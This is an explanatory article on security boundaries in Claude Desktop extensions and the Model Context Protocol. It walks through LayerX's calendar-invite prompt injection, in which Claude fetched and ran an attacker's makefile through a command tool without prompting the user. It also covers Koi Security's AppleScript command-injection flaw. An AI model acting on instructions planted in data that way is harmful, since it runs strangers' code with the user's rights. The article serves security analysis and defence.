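# Trust boundaries in AI desktop extensions and Model Context Protocol connectors

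## How desktop extensions connect a model to a computer

A desktop extension is a small program that a user installs into an AI application so that its language model can work with files, programs and services on the user's computer. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for its Claude models, accepts such extensions, as do a few other applications. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. An extension turns some of the model's output into actions, such as opening a folder, querying a database or starting another program.

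Desktop extensions are built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Until then, developers wrote a separate adapter for each pairing of a model with a data source. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, call this the M × N integration problem, because M models and N sources need up to M × N adapters. With a common protocol, each application and each source needs only one implementation, so the total falls to about M + N. In July 2026, the MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, though automated builds presumably account for many of them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

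The same applications also read text that strangers wrote, including calendar invitations, web pages and messages. That text enters the same conversation as tools that can act on the user's computer. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, and security engineers expect a check there. If the check is missing, the worst outcome is remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider runs code of their choosing on someone else's computer.

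### From the user's sentence to a finished tool call

An MCP connection has a host, a client and a server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the application the user talks to. It runs the conversation with the model and manages the connections. Each client inside the host handles the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. A server is a program that offers tools or data to the host, and despite the name it may be a short script on the user's laptop. Claude users more often see the word "connector", the user-facing name for a link to an MCP server, usually one that belongs to an online service such as Google Calendar.

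A user might install a small file-reading extension and type "Summarise notes.txt". Anthropic's developer guide *Build an MCPB (Bundled Local MCP Server)* contains the code for such an extension, with one tool that lists the files in a folder and another that reads a file.

Before the model can use either tool, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name (here `read_file`), a description in ordinary English and an input schema that formally defines the tool's arguments. The host combines the tools from all connected servers into one registry and gives it to the model with the conversation.

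The model then generates text, which can include a tool call that gives the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case `read_file` and the path `notes.txt`. Generating the call does not read the file. The host finds the call in the model's output and may show an approval prompt, a dialog where the user can allow the call once or always. A human "SHOULD" always be able to refuse under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this step. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation and "MUST" an obligation, so a host that never shows a prompt still conforms.

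Once the host allows the call, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifying number. The server runs an ordinary function that opens the file, then returns a result with the same number and the contents of `notes.txt` as an item of type "text". The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model either writes a summary for the user or makes another tool call, so one user message can lead to many calls.

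The model can reach the file only through the host, and Gaire and colleagues identify this mediation as the main security boundary in Model Context Protocol. How much it protects depends on what the host checks, and the protocol leaves those checks to each application. It standardizes only the exchange of context, so each application decides how to use the model and manage what the model reads.

The 28 July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol changed the messages between client and server. Previously, the two began with a handshake and then kept a session. The new version removed both, and every request now carries its own version number and capabilities. The order of list, call and result stayed the same.

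### Local servers, remote servers and the stdio transport

A remote server runs on someone else's computer, and the client reaches it over the web. A local server runs on the user's computer and normally uses the stdio transport, which Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines. The client launches the server as a child process, a program that another program starts. Every process has a standard input, a standard output and a separate stream for error messages. The client writes requests to the server's input, one per line, and reads the answers from its output. To end the connection, the client closes the server's input, waits for the server to exit, and terminates it by force if it does not. If the server crashes, the client should restart it.

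These rules cover message format, cancellation, shutdown and restart, but not which files the child process may open, which network addresses it may contact or which other programs it may start. Gaire and colleagues associate stdio with "local process isolation", which is correct in the narrow sense that host and server have separate memory, so a crash in one need not crash the other. The server still has the same access to the user's files as any other program would.

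A flaw in a server first endangers the computer the server runs on. Local servers run on the user's computer. Remote connectors run on the service provider's machines, and Claude reaches them through Anthropic's infrastructure. But a remote connector can still harm the user's computer by delivering hostile text that the model then passes to a local server in a tool call. An ingestion tool brings text written by outsiders into the model's context, and an execution tool can run commands or programs on the user's computer.

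Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or look into another server, and that the host controls any interaction between them. A calendar server therefore cannot see messages between the host and a file server. But the results from both servers enter one context, and one model writes the arguments for calls to both. In one attack that crossed between servers this way, a calendar event led Claude Desktop to run code, and neither server had to contact the other.

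### What is in an .mcpb file

Installing a local server was at first a job for developers, who had to install a language runtime such as Node.js or Python, edit a configuration file by hand and resolve conflicts between software packages. Anthropic introduced desktop extensions in 2025 to remove these steps. An extension is a zip archive whose name ends in `.mcpb`, for MCP Bundle (older files end in `.dxt` and still work). It contains the server's code, the libraries the code needs, a `manifest.json` file and an optional icon. Claude Desktop includes Node.js, so most extensions need no other software installed. Anthropic has since transferred the format to the Model Context Protocol project so that other applications can adopt it.

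The manifest contains a description for the user and launch instructions for the host. Its specification, MCPB (2025), requires a manifest version, a name, a version number, a description, an author and a `server` entry. Most other fields are optional.

| Field | Contents | Use by the host |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `author` | Identity of the extension | Shows it to the user |
| `server.mcp_config` | A command, its arguments and its environment variables | Starts the server process |
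| `user_config` | Settings for the user to fill in, such as a folder or a password-like API key | Builds a settings form and passes the values to the server |
| `tools`, `tools_generated` | A list of tools, and a flag for further tools that appear only at run time | Describes the extension in advance |
| `compatibility` | Operating systems and software versions | Establishes whether the extension fits the machine |

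User settings reach the server through placeholders in the manifest. When Claude Desktop launches the server, it replaces a placeholder such as `${user_config.api_key}` with the user's key. If the developer has marked a setting as sensitive, the host keeps it in the operating system's secure store, which Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026) identifies as Keychain on macOS and Credential Manager on Windows. This protects the key on disk, but at launch the host passes it to the server as an environment variable or an argument, and the server process then holds it in readable form.

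Users can install an extension by double-clicking the file, dragging it into the Claude Desktop window or using the settings menu, according to Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB*. Each method opens a window where the user reviews the extension's details, enters any required settings and approves the installation. Claude Desktop also has a built-in directory of extensions that Anthropic staff review for quality and security. Developers who submit an extension must supply test credentials (if applicable), a privacy policy, working examples for each tool and annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that describe a tool's behaviour.

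The review does not cover every extension, because users can install an `.mcpb` file from outside the directory through the advanced settings. Extensions from the directory update automatically by default, so the code on the machine may later differ from the code the user first agreed to run. Administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can restrict staff to an approved list of extensions.

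### What the manifest does not limit

No field in the manifest specification restricts what the process can do. Version 0.2, from September 2025, has no entry for permitted files, network addresses or programs, and the launch command can be any command. Anthropic's developer guide, whose example uses the later version 0.4, states that the manifest has no `permissions` block, that the server runs with the user's full privileges, and that "Sandboxing is entirely your job." A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach.

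An extension may ask the user to select "Allowed Directories" in a native folder picker, but the host only passes the selected path to the server. Whether the server stays inside that folder depends on the server's own code. Users can easily get a different impression, because the request resembles a phone app asking for access to photos. In the sample in Anthropic's guide, the file-reading function joins the chosen folder to the path in the model's arguments and opens the result without checking it, so a path that goes up to a parent folder can reach files outside the chosen one. Directly below the sample, Anthropic tells developers to validate paths and refuse any that escape the folder.

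The guide also suggests using roots, a protocol feature that lets a host send a server the list of directories the user has approved. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates roots. They will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt them.

Developers of well-behaved extensions have also complained about the lack of declared permissions. In *Feature Request*, jqnatividad (2026), who maintains the table-processing tool qsv, objects to the warning that Claude Desktop displays at installation: "Installing will grant access to everything on your computer." The developer finds this alarming and inaccurate because the qsv extension works only in folders the user selects. The request proposes a manifest field where an extension would declare the scope of its file access, with a milder warning for a narrow scope.

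The existing warning is more accurate about security, though. It describes what the process could do, whereas qsv stays within narrower limits only because of how its code is written. The proposed field would at first be informational, and the operating system would not enforce it until later. Until then, a careless or malicious developer could declare a narrow scope for an extension, which would get the milder warning but keep the same access.

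### Running with the user's rights

When one program starts another, the operating system normally runs the new process under the same account. Claude Desktop runs under the logged-in user's account, and so does every local server it launches. These servers can read and change the user's documents, read login keys and browser data in the home folder, send data over the network, and start other programs.

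Computer scientists call rights of this kind ambient authority. A process holds them because of who started it, whether or not its task needs them. The file-reading extension needs access to only one folder but has access to the user's whole account.

The phrase "full system privileges" in press accounts of extension flaws usually refers to the rights of the user's account, not administrator rights ("root" on macOS and Linux). A process with ordinary user rights cannot normally replace protected parts of the operating system, install a driver or read another user's files unless someone enters a password or approves a request for higher rights. macOS also prompts the user before a program first opens certain folders, such as Documents, but permission given to an application generally extends to the processes it starts. If the user launches the host with administrator rights, the servers inherit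 them.

An intruder who wants the documents, source code, saved logins and email on a personal computer has little need for administrator rights, because these all belong to the user's account. Gaire and colleagues describe the model under MCP as a component with "shell-level privileges", meaning it can run commands as if at a terminal. That description fits only when an installed server can run commands or has a flaw that lets a caller do so.

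### The comparison with browser extensions

Anthropic compares installing a desktop extension to installing a browser extension, and the Model Context Protocol project compares the bundle format to Google Chrome's `.crx` files. The similarity is in the packaging. A Chrome extension also has a manifest, but the manifest must list the permissions the extension needs, and Chrome blocks functions that aren't listed. The extension's code runs inside the browser's sandbox, where it cannot freely open files or start programs. To reach the rest of the computer, it must exchange messages with a separate program already installed there, and that program's configuration must list the extension as allowed to connect.

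A Chrome extension with permission for all websites can still read the user's webmail and banking pages, but it would need a flaw in the browser, or help from an outside program, to run code on the operating system. A desktop extension already runs outside the browser. Extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code, which Model Context Protocol also mentions, are a better comparison because they run with the editor's own rights.

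MCP allows a stricter arrangement. Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol MCP understanding security risks and controls* recommends running local servers in a sandbox that limits them to explicitly allowed resources, and Anthropic uses a virtual machine to contain code in Claude Cowork. The developer of an ordinary `.mcpb` extension has to build any such limit.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

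Older software can keep commands separate from data. A program that queries a database can send the query with blanks in it and supply the values separately, so that a customer's name containing database commands is treated only as a name. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. The host combines its own instructions, the user's message, the tool descriptions and the tool results into one long sequence, and the model computes its output from all of it. Markers in the sequence show which part came from the user and which from a tool. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight, but this training doesn't guarantee that they will. Gaire and colleagues observe that many MCP implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation.

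MCP relies on models acting on tool results, so a rule forbidding this would not work either. When a tool returns an error, such as a date in the past, the host should pass the message to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again. Servers that need to keep state between calls return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model has to copy into the next call. Useful work therefore depends on text from one tool shaping the call to another, and hostile text can shape calls in the same way.

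In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that a model reads while doing a task for its user, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no account on the victim's computer. A sentence in a web page or a meeting invitation may be enough if the model reads it while a powerful tool is available.

The programs involved may all work as their developers intended, so security researchers call the result a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file there, and the compiler overwrote the file. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* applies the general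 idea to MCP servers. The protocol's own *Security Best Practices* uses the term for a narrower flaw, in which a malicious client obtains login codes through an intermediary server without the user's proper consent. The calendar and web-page attacks are confused deputy attacks in Hardy's broader sense.

### Where a check could stand

In its 2026 documentation, Anthropic calls `.mcpb` extensions the "secondary distribution path" and recommends remote servers for listing in its directory. It advises developers to build a remote server if the server only contacts a cloud service, since users gain nothing from running it locally. It still suggests extensions for reading local files, controlling desktop applications and reaching systems behind a company firewall. If developers follow this advice, fewer servers will run on users' machines, but the remaining ones will be those that need deep access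 to the machine.

The path from a stranger's text to an action on the computer, with the places where a check could stand, looks like this:

```
Outside text (calendar event, web page, message)
      |
Ingestion tool
      |   <- check: record the source of the text, or filter it
Model     <- check: training to resist instructions in data
      |   <- check: approval prompt, or a rule that blocks the call
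Execution tool
      |   <- check: sandbox around the process
The user's computer
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require a host to record provenance, meaning the source of each piece of data as it moves through the system. Its specification requires servers to validate their inputs and sanitise their outputs, but clients, which belong to the host, only "SHOULD" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and validate results before passing them to the model. The stricter requirements therefore apply to the programs with the least information about a request. An execution tool receives a name and some arguments, which don't show whether the request began with the user or with a web page. Only the host has access to both the origin of the request and the resulting tool call.

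## A calendar event that led Claude Desktop to run code

The security company LayerX showed that one Google Calendar entry could lead Claude Desktop to download a stranger's code and run it. Roy Paz, its principal security researcher, described the attack on 9 February 2026 in LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. He combined an ingestion tool with an execution tool and did not have to break into either.

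The Google Calendar connector was the ingestion tool, and Desktop Commander was the execution tool. Desktop Commander is a third-party local MCP server that lets a model run terminal commands and work with files on the user's computer. People install it for these abilities, for example so that Claude can build software or reorganise a project folder.

### From a vague request to a running makefile

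In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar "and then take care of it for me." One event, titled "Task Management," contained instructions to fetch a code repository from GitHub, save it in a folder on the C: drive, and then run the repository's makefile.

A makefile is a text file of commands for building a program. When someone runs the tool `make`, it carries out those commands under that person's account. The commands usually call a compiler, but whoever writes the makefile can include any command, such as one that copies login keys or installs a program that starts with the computer.

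Mapped onto MCP's sequence of calls and results, the attack runs like this:

1. The model calls the calendar connector, which returns the text of the events as a tool result.
2. Claude Desktop adds that text to the conversation, where the model also has the user's request and the descriptions of Desktop Commander's tools.
3. The model generates a call to Desktop Commander with a command that fetches the repository. Claude Desktop passes the call on without asking the user.
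4. Desktop Commander runs the command, and the attacker's files arrive on the computer.
5. The model makes another call, this time to run the makefile, and the attacker's commands run with the rights of the user's account.

LayerX does not list the individual calls, and the model may have combined the last two steps into one command. Either way, the outcome is remote code execution.

The event contained no malicious code. It would look like a developer's reminder to update a project, whether to a filter or to a person glancing at the calendar. The harmful code is in the repository, which the attacker can change after sending the event.

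The calendar event is an indirect prompt injection, even though Paz writes that he used no obfuscation, hidden instructions or adversarial prompt engineering. His description fits the event's style, since the text is in plain English and doesn't try to impersonate the user or override Claude's rules.

LayerX also states that the event "reliably" triggers the behaviour, but gives no number of trials, success rate or model version. Paz was looking for the most generic event that would work, and he notes that small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour considerably. This suggests he tried several versions, though he reports no failures. One success is enough to prove that the path exists, but it is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against a user who phrases the request differently.

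### What failed when every part worked

The calendar connector returned the events the user had asked about. Desktop Commander ran a command, which is its purpose, and `make` followed the makefile. There was no memory error or missing password check for a developer to patch.

Combining the two connectors let an outsider who could write a calendar event also choose, through the model, the arguments of a tool with the full permissions of the user's account. LayerX blames the absence of "hardcoded safeguards" against such a workflow. *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, by Geordie, a company that sells governance tools for AI agents, analyses the same gap in terms of permissions. The calendar connector has access to calendar data, which the user granted through Google, while Desktop Commander has the permissions of the user's account on the computer. Calendar data can direct Desktop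 Commander's actions without fresh authorisation, which made Claude Desktop a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

Paz puts much of the blame on how Claude interpreted the request. He argues that a human assistant would have taken "take care of it" to mean resolving scheduling conflicts, and he calls Claude's broader assumption "the critical failure". But the request is more ambiguous than he suggests. The user did ask Claude to act on the events, and if one of them had said "book a table for four", Claude would have been right to book it. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a calendar could not have done what this user wanted.

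A sensible human assistant who found a note telling them to download and run a program would probably ask who had written it. Google Calendar records the organiser of each event, but according to LayerX, Claude Desktop had no rule that made running a command depend on who organised the event.

The available tools also determined how bad the result could be. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* reports that in January 2026, researchers at the company Miggo described how calendar invitations could lead Google's Gemini model to leak private data. LayerX also used hostile text in a calendar event, but could go from reading data to running code because Desktop Commander was in the same conversation.

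### How many people were exposed

LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 desktop extensions, but does not explain how it counted them. It names only one tool that executes code. An extension that only reads PDF files, for example, runs with the user's rights but does not let the model run a makefile. If the 50 include extensions like that, many of the users LayerX counted could not have been harmed by this attack.

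The count could also be too low. Geordie's *Technical Advisory* (2026) points out that users who set up MCP servers by hand face the same risk from the same pair of tools. The `.mcpb` format makes the pair easier to assemble, and users may assume that someone has vetted whatever they find in a marketplace. A useful estimate would count people who have both kinds of tool active and have allowed the execution tool to run without prompts, but LayerX's figures do not measure that.

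LayerX reports a demonstration and names no victim. The OECD's AI incident monitor nevertheless classes the finding as an incident that caused direct harm, in an AI-generated entry titled *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*. The entry gives no evidence of a real attack, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

### Whether the attack was "zero-click"

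LayerX calls the flaw "zero-click". Security researchers normally reserve that term for attacks that need no action from the victim, such as one that exploits a phone's messaging software when a message arrives. LayerX's calendar event does nothing on arrival, and several conditions have to hold before it can do harm.

The attacker first has to get the event into the victim's calendar. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) quotes LayerX describing a "malicious Google Calendar invite", so an invitation is the likely route. Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations from unknown senders appear automatically. If they do, the event is added without any action by the victim.

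The user must also have connected the calendar. Geordie reports that the connector comes with Claude Desktop but is off until the user enables it and signs in to Google. Desktop Commander does not come with Claude Desktop, so the user has to install it separately. The demonstration also needs `git` and `make`, which are standard on many developers' machines but do not ship with Windows. An attacker could avoid needing these two tools by asking for a different command.

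According to LayerX, no confirmation prompt appeared. An Anthropic spokesperson told Security Boulevard that the user must have "granted permission to run them without prompts". Both accounts can be true, because Claude Desktop would have had no reason to ask again if the user had earlier allowed Desktop Commander's command tool permanently. LayerX does not describe the permission settings in its test, so it is unclear whether a user who approves each call separately would have seen a warning.

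Finally, the user has to ask Claude to read the calendar and act on it. LayerX says the interaction "began with" this request but also that the attack "requires no user interaction", which is hard to reconcile. It defends the label on the grounds that the request is harmless and the victim never opens a link, a file or the event itself. That makes the attack harder to notice than most phishing, but it still begins with the user's request, so "no further click" would be a more accurate name.

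### How the severity score depends on the assumptions

LayerX gave the flaw 10.0, the maximum score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he had used CVSS versions 3.0 and 4.0 (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). LayerX's report does not list the individual choices behind the score, but some can be deduced from the formula.

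Under version 3.1, whose base formula is almost identical to that of 3.0, an analyst rates how easy the attack is and how much damage it does. Here the attacker works over the network and needs no account on the victim's machine, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high. The analyst still has to choose three ratings. User interaction is either required or not. Attack complexity is high if success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control, and low otherwise. Scope is "changed" if the attack reaches beyond the authority of the vulnerable component, for example from a web page into the operating system.

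With changed scope, the calculation is:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × complexity × 0.85 × interaction
Score = 1.08 × (6.048 + Exploitability)

complexity:   low = 0.77    high = 0.44
interaction:  none = 0.85   required = 0.62
```

The two fixed factors of 0.85 represent network access and the lack of any need for an account, and 6.048 is the value for high impact of all three kinds. The standard caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. With no interaction and low complexity, exploitability is 3.887 and the formula gives 10.73, which becomes 10.0. If the attack requires interaction, exploitability falls to 2.835 and the score to 9.6. If it also has high complexity, exploitability falls to 1.620 and the score to 8.3. If the scope is unchanged, the impact value is 5.873 and the formula omits the factor of 1.08.

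| User interaction | Attack complexity | Scope changed | Scope unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Required | Low | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| None | High | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Required | High | 8.3 | 7.5 |

A score of 10.0 is therefore possible only if the attack needs no user interaction. Here the user has to make a request first, so the highest defensible score is 9.6. Geordie makes a similar point by comparing the case with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library. Log4Shell scored 10.0, and an attacker could exploit it by sending a request to a server, without anyone at the other end doing anything.

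Complexity affects the score more than user interaction does, and is harder to determine. Geordie gives great weight to the fact that users must add the connector and the execution tool. But under the 3.1 standard, analysts should assume that the vulnerable configuration is already in place, so those steps should not lower the base score. The better argument for high complexity is that the attacker cannot control how the user phrases the request or how the model responds to it. A success rate over repeated trials would help settle this, but LayerX did not publish one.

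Scope can also be read either way. Claude Desktop and Desktop Commander run under the same account on the same computer, which suggests unchanged scope. But text governed by Google's permissions ends up controlling actions governed by the operating system's, which suggests changed scope. If complexity is counted as low, based on LayerX's claim that the attack is reliable, the score is 9.6 with changed scope and 8.8 with unchanged scope. Under CVSS, scores of 9.0 and above are "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", so the choice of scope alone determines the label.

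Geordie's own figures are somewhat lower. In its blog post, Geordie proposes a range of 7.6 to 8.0 without listing metric values, and calls this "Critical/High", although the whole range is in the high band. Its advisory gives 7.7 under version 4.0. That version has no scope metric and rates effects on other systems separately. Geordie rates those effects as low or none. Version 4.0 also has a metric for conditions in the target's set-up, which Geordie marks as present, and distinguishes active from passive user interaction. Geordie chose passive, which fits the calendar request well because it covers victims who do something ordinary without overriding any protection.

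In the same advisory, Geordie then rates the flaw "Medium" overall, combining the 7.7 with a score of 4.0 for risks specific to AI agents. The two scores average 5.85, which is in the medium band and may be how Geordie reached the label. Its written reasons, that the attack belongs to a known class and that manual MCP set-ups have the same problem, are weaker because neither makes the damage any smaller. The preconditions do matter to a company estimating its own exposure, because a computer without an execution tool is not vulnerable to this attack.

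### Who should have prevented it

LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic, which declined to fix it because it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine. A threat model is the set of attackers and situations that a product's designers intend to defend against. Anthropic described MCP in Claude Desktop as a local development tool, where users choose the servers and grant the permissions. It told Security Boulevard that the user's configuration and the computer's existing security controls therefore define the security boundary. MCP servers warrant the same care as any third-party software.

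Anthropic's spokesperson Jennifer Martinez also told CSO Online that prompt injection affects all language models and that the company is working on it with the rest of the industry. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* gives another reason for the refusal, which it attributes to LayerX: a fix would limit Claude's autonomy and its freedom to combine tools. LayerX's report does not contain this explanation, and in its quoted statements Anthropic cites the user's choices instead.

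Anthropic's position has some merit. As Geordie stresses, Claude Desktop cannot run code in its default installation. Someone who adds a tool for running commands and lets it run without approval prompts has knowingly accepted considerable risk.

The comparison with third-party software covers only part of the problem, though. Such caution helps a user avoid a dishonest program, but Desktop Commander was not dishonest. A careful user could inspect it, find nothing wrong, and connect a calendar months later without realising that the combination created a new danger. A standing permission has the same weakness, because the user who grants it is probably thinking of their own requests, but it also covers commands that come from a stranger's calendar event.

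Anthropic's description of the product as a development tool also fits poorly with its marketing. When it launched desktop extensions, Anthropic wrote that it was making powerful MCP servers "accessible to everyone—not just developers." On its help page about deploying extensions, it now tells businesses that extensions "eliminate the traditional tradeoff between security and usability." Leaving security decisions to users can be reasonable when they are professional developers, but it is harder to justify when the company has told them they don't need to be.

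Geordie, which mostly defends Anthropic on the facts, makes the related criticism that users are responsible for their configuration but have few tools for managing it. It says they need to see which combinations of servers are dangerous and to control what passes between them.

LayerX argues that Anthropic made worse choices than its competitors. Paz told CSO Online that he had compared desktop extensions with Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and that those products asked for permission before the agent went beyond the user's explicit instruction, while Claude did not. This would be strong evidence that a confirmation step is practical, but the CSO Online article gives no tasks, settings or results. If Paz had permanently allowed Desktop Commander, as Anthropic's statement implies, the comparison would also depend on whether he had given the other products equivalent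 permission.

LayerX's Eyal Arazi added that most competitors build their agents into browsers, whose sandbox keeps an attacker away from the operating system. The sandbox does limit the possible damage, but it has little to do with whether a product requires the user's approval before acting, and an agent confined to a browser cannot do the local work people install Desktop Commander to do. Arazi also described Claude as a Chrome extension paired with a desktop agent, but the attack in LayerX's report runs through Claude Desktop and needs no browser extension.

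Other specialists interviewed by CSO Online accepted LayerX's facts but disagreed about who was to blame. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai, said that autonomous agents are meant to chain actions together, so nobody can "fix" it. He said businesses should control which extensions their staff use, as they would with any privileged software, though he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former security director at Walmart, said there is no common standard for what an AI application may reach. Without one, he argued, each vendor can only invent its own patchwork of rights.

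Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC saw a young software company extending its product into an area it did not yet understand, and he rejected the idea that such flaws are inevitable with agents. Rock Lambros, chief executive of the security firm RockCyber, said Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming agent, but then shipped desktop extensions without one. This suggests that Anthropic was capable of isolating the extensions. The same sandbox might not suit Desktop Commander, whose users want it to reach their files and programs, but even a loose one could have kept a makefile's commands from reaching login keys.

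The disagreement is largely about how difficult and disruptive a fix would be. Geordie considers three options. Disabling tool chaining would remove much of the product's value, separating privileges would break legitimate workflows, and reliable defences against prompt injection do not exist. Paz also expects the work to be hard and mentions weeks of effort and a full redesign.

But later in the same post, Geordie recommends a narrower measure that its list leaves out. It would require explicit human authorisation for high-risk operations such as running code. Claude could still read the calendar, move meetings and draft replies on its own, and would stop only before running a command. This is close to LayerX's demand for informed consent at least once before calendar data reaches an execution tool, and to the "confirmation gate" that Lambros found missing. People who use Desktop Commander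 all day would see more prompts, and the benefit would depend on whether they read them.

Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro says in The Decoder that, as a rule of thumb, an agent should have at most two of four capabilities at once: external communication, access to sensitive data, processing of untrusted content, and long-term storage. The LayerX set-up breaks this rule with only two tools, because the calendar connector brings in untrusted content and Desktop Commander can supply the other three capabilities. Schneider concedes that agents often have all four in practice because this makes them more powerful, and he accepts the risk when people take it deliberately.

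Geordie's immediate advice is to avoid enabling the two kinds of tool together, or to run Claude Desktop in a virtual machine. Separating the tools stops this attack, as long as users remember to do it. A virtual machine protects the rest of the computer, but not the email and calendar accounts that the agent can still reach.

Paz calls for a "shared responsibility" model, like those cloud providers already publish, that states who is responsible for each layer of an AI tool's security. For the calendar attack, a sensible division would make the user responsible for installing Desktop Commander and the host's vendor responsible for warning about or stopping a command that originates in a stranger's text.

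Both companies that analysed the flaw have a commercial interest in it. LayerX sold browser security and advised keeping MCP connectors off any system where security matters. Geordie sells governance for AI agents and concluded that the case was an opportunity for governance. Their accounts of the mechanism agree, and Anthropic has not disputed the mechanism, so the commercial interest matters mainly for the severity ratings and the recommendations.

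### Whether Anthropic had promised a sandbox

Some coverage suggested that Anthropic had misled its customers. The news aggregator Briefly, summarizing The Register's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, says the extensions are "marketed as sandboxed". It also quotes a critic who says their "container" falls well short of a real sandbox such as Windows Sandbox or VMware.

Anthropic's pages do not support this. *Desktop extensions*, in a copy from July 2026, states that extensions "run locally with user permissions" and can access what the user can access. It does not mention a sandbox or a container. The launch announcement, in a copy from October 2026, lists its safeguards as secure storage for passwords and keys, automatic updates and a way to audit installed extensions. For businesses, it adds central management through Windows Group Policy and the option to block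 particular extensions or publishers. None of these safeguards limits what a running extension can do. Anthropic may have changed the wording since February, so it may have made the claim earlier.

A reader could still have thought that extensions were restricted. The launch announcement says that the installation window displays the extension's "Required permissions and configuration", although the manifest cannot restrict an extension. The help page for businesses promises "secure access" to local resources. Anthropic's developer guide is much more direct, but ordinary users have little reason to read it.

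### What has changed since February

Anthropic does not appear to have announced a fix for the behaviour LayerX reported. Akamai has since bought LayerX and republished the report under Paz's name. That version still says the flaw is unfixed, but it repeats the original text, so it isn't evidence of how Claude Desktop behaves now.

The controls in Anthropic's documentation are mostly for organisations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist*, the allowlist on Team and Enterprise plans is off by default, so staff can install any extension in the directory until an owner switches it on. Switching it on removes the extensions already installed and blocks any that the owner has not approved. The allowlist would stop the calendar attack if the owner approved no extensions that can run code. But owners approve extensions one at a time, so an owner could allow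 Desktop Commander for good reasons while staff also have their calendars connected.

Anthropic's July 2026 documentation describes a more precise control for servers that administrators deploy to company computers. The administrator can set each tool to "allow", "ask" or "blocked". If an administrator deployed Desktop Commander this way and set its command tool to "ask", Claude Desktop would have to prompt the user before fetching the repository, even if the user would rather not be asked. The setting does not depend on where a command came from, so the user would see the same kind of prompt for their own requests as for a stranger's.

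Security researchers have found other ways for a less trusted source to reach Claude Desktop. Gal Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described one in November 2026 that used Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to the desktop application. A malicious browser extension with control of the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same account. Weizman reports that Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but that other Claude features still let the web direct an agent on the user's computer.

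## A web page that reached the shell through Anthropic's own extensions

Three extensions written by Anthropic let a web page run commands on a user's computer. Unlike the calendar attack, this did not require the user to have installed a tool for running commands. The extensions connected Claude Desktop to Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, and Koi Security, a company that researches risks in software extensions, counted more than 350,000 downloads. Koi reported the flaw to Anthropic in July 2025, seven months before LayerX published its finding.

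### How a quotation mark can turn text into a command

All three extensions used AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac applications. When the model called the Chrome extension to open a link, the extension inserted the address the model supplied, unchanged, into a fixed one-line script that opened it in Chrome. The extension then ran the script.

This is safe only if the value stays inside its quotation marks. AppleScript text sits between two double quotes, as Apple explains in its language guide, and the operator `&` joins pieces of text. A made-up script that greets someone by name shows what can go wrong:

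```
Template:  display dialog "Hello, NAME"

Value:     Ann
Script:    display dialog "Hello, Ann"
Shows:     Hello, Ann

Value:     " & (3 * 7) & "
Script:    display dialog "Hello, " & (3 * 7) & ""
Shows:     Hello, 21
```

The first quotation mark in the second value closes the string early. AppleScript then treats `3 * 7` as part of the program and evaluates it. This multiplication is harmless, but an attacker could put a command in the same place. Security specialists call this command injection, which is decades older than language models.

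The mistake is especially dangerous in AppleScript because the `do shell script` command passes text to the shell, the program that runs typed commands in a terminal. According to Apple's technical note, the shell always runs as a child of the process running the script, whichever application the script addresses. The attacker's command therefore ran outside Chrome's sandbox, with the rights of the user's account, even though the script was addressed to Chrome.

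Koi tested the flaw with a harmless command that created a file in the temporary folder. It uses the Chrome extension to explain the mechanism and reports that the other two extensions had the same problem. If the unescaped values in those two extensions included the text of messages or notes, ordinary use could have revealed the bug, because a stray quotation mark usually makes a script fail.

### From an ordinary question to a link

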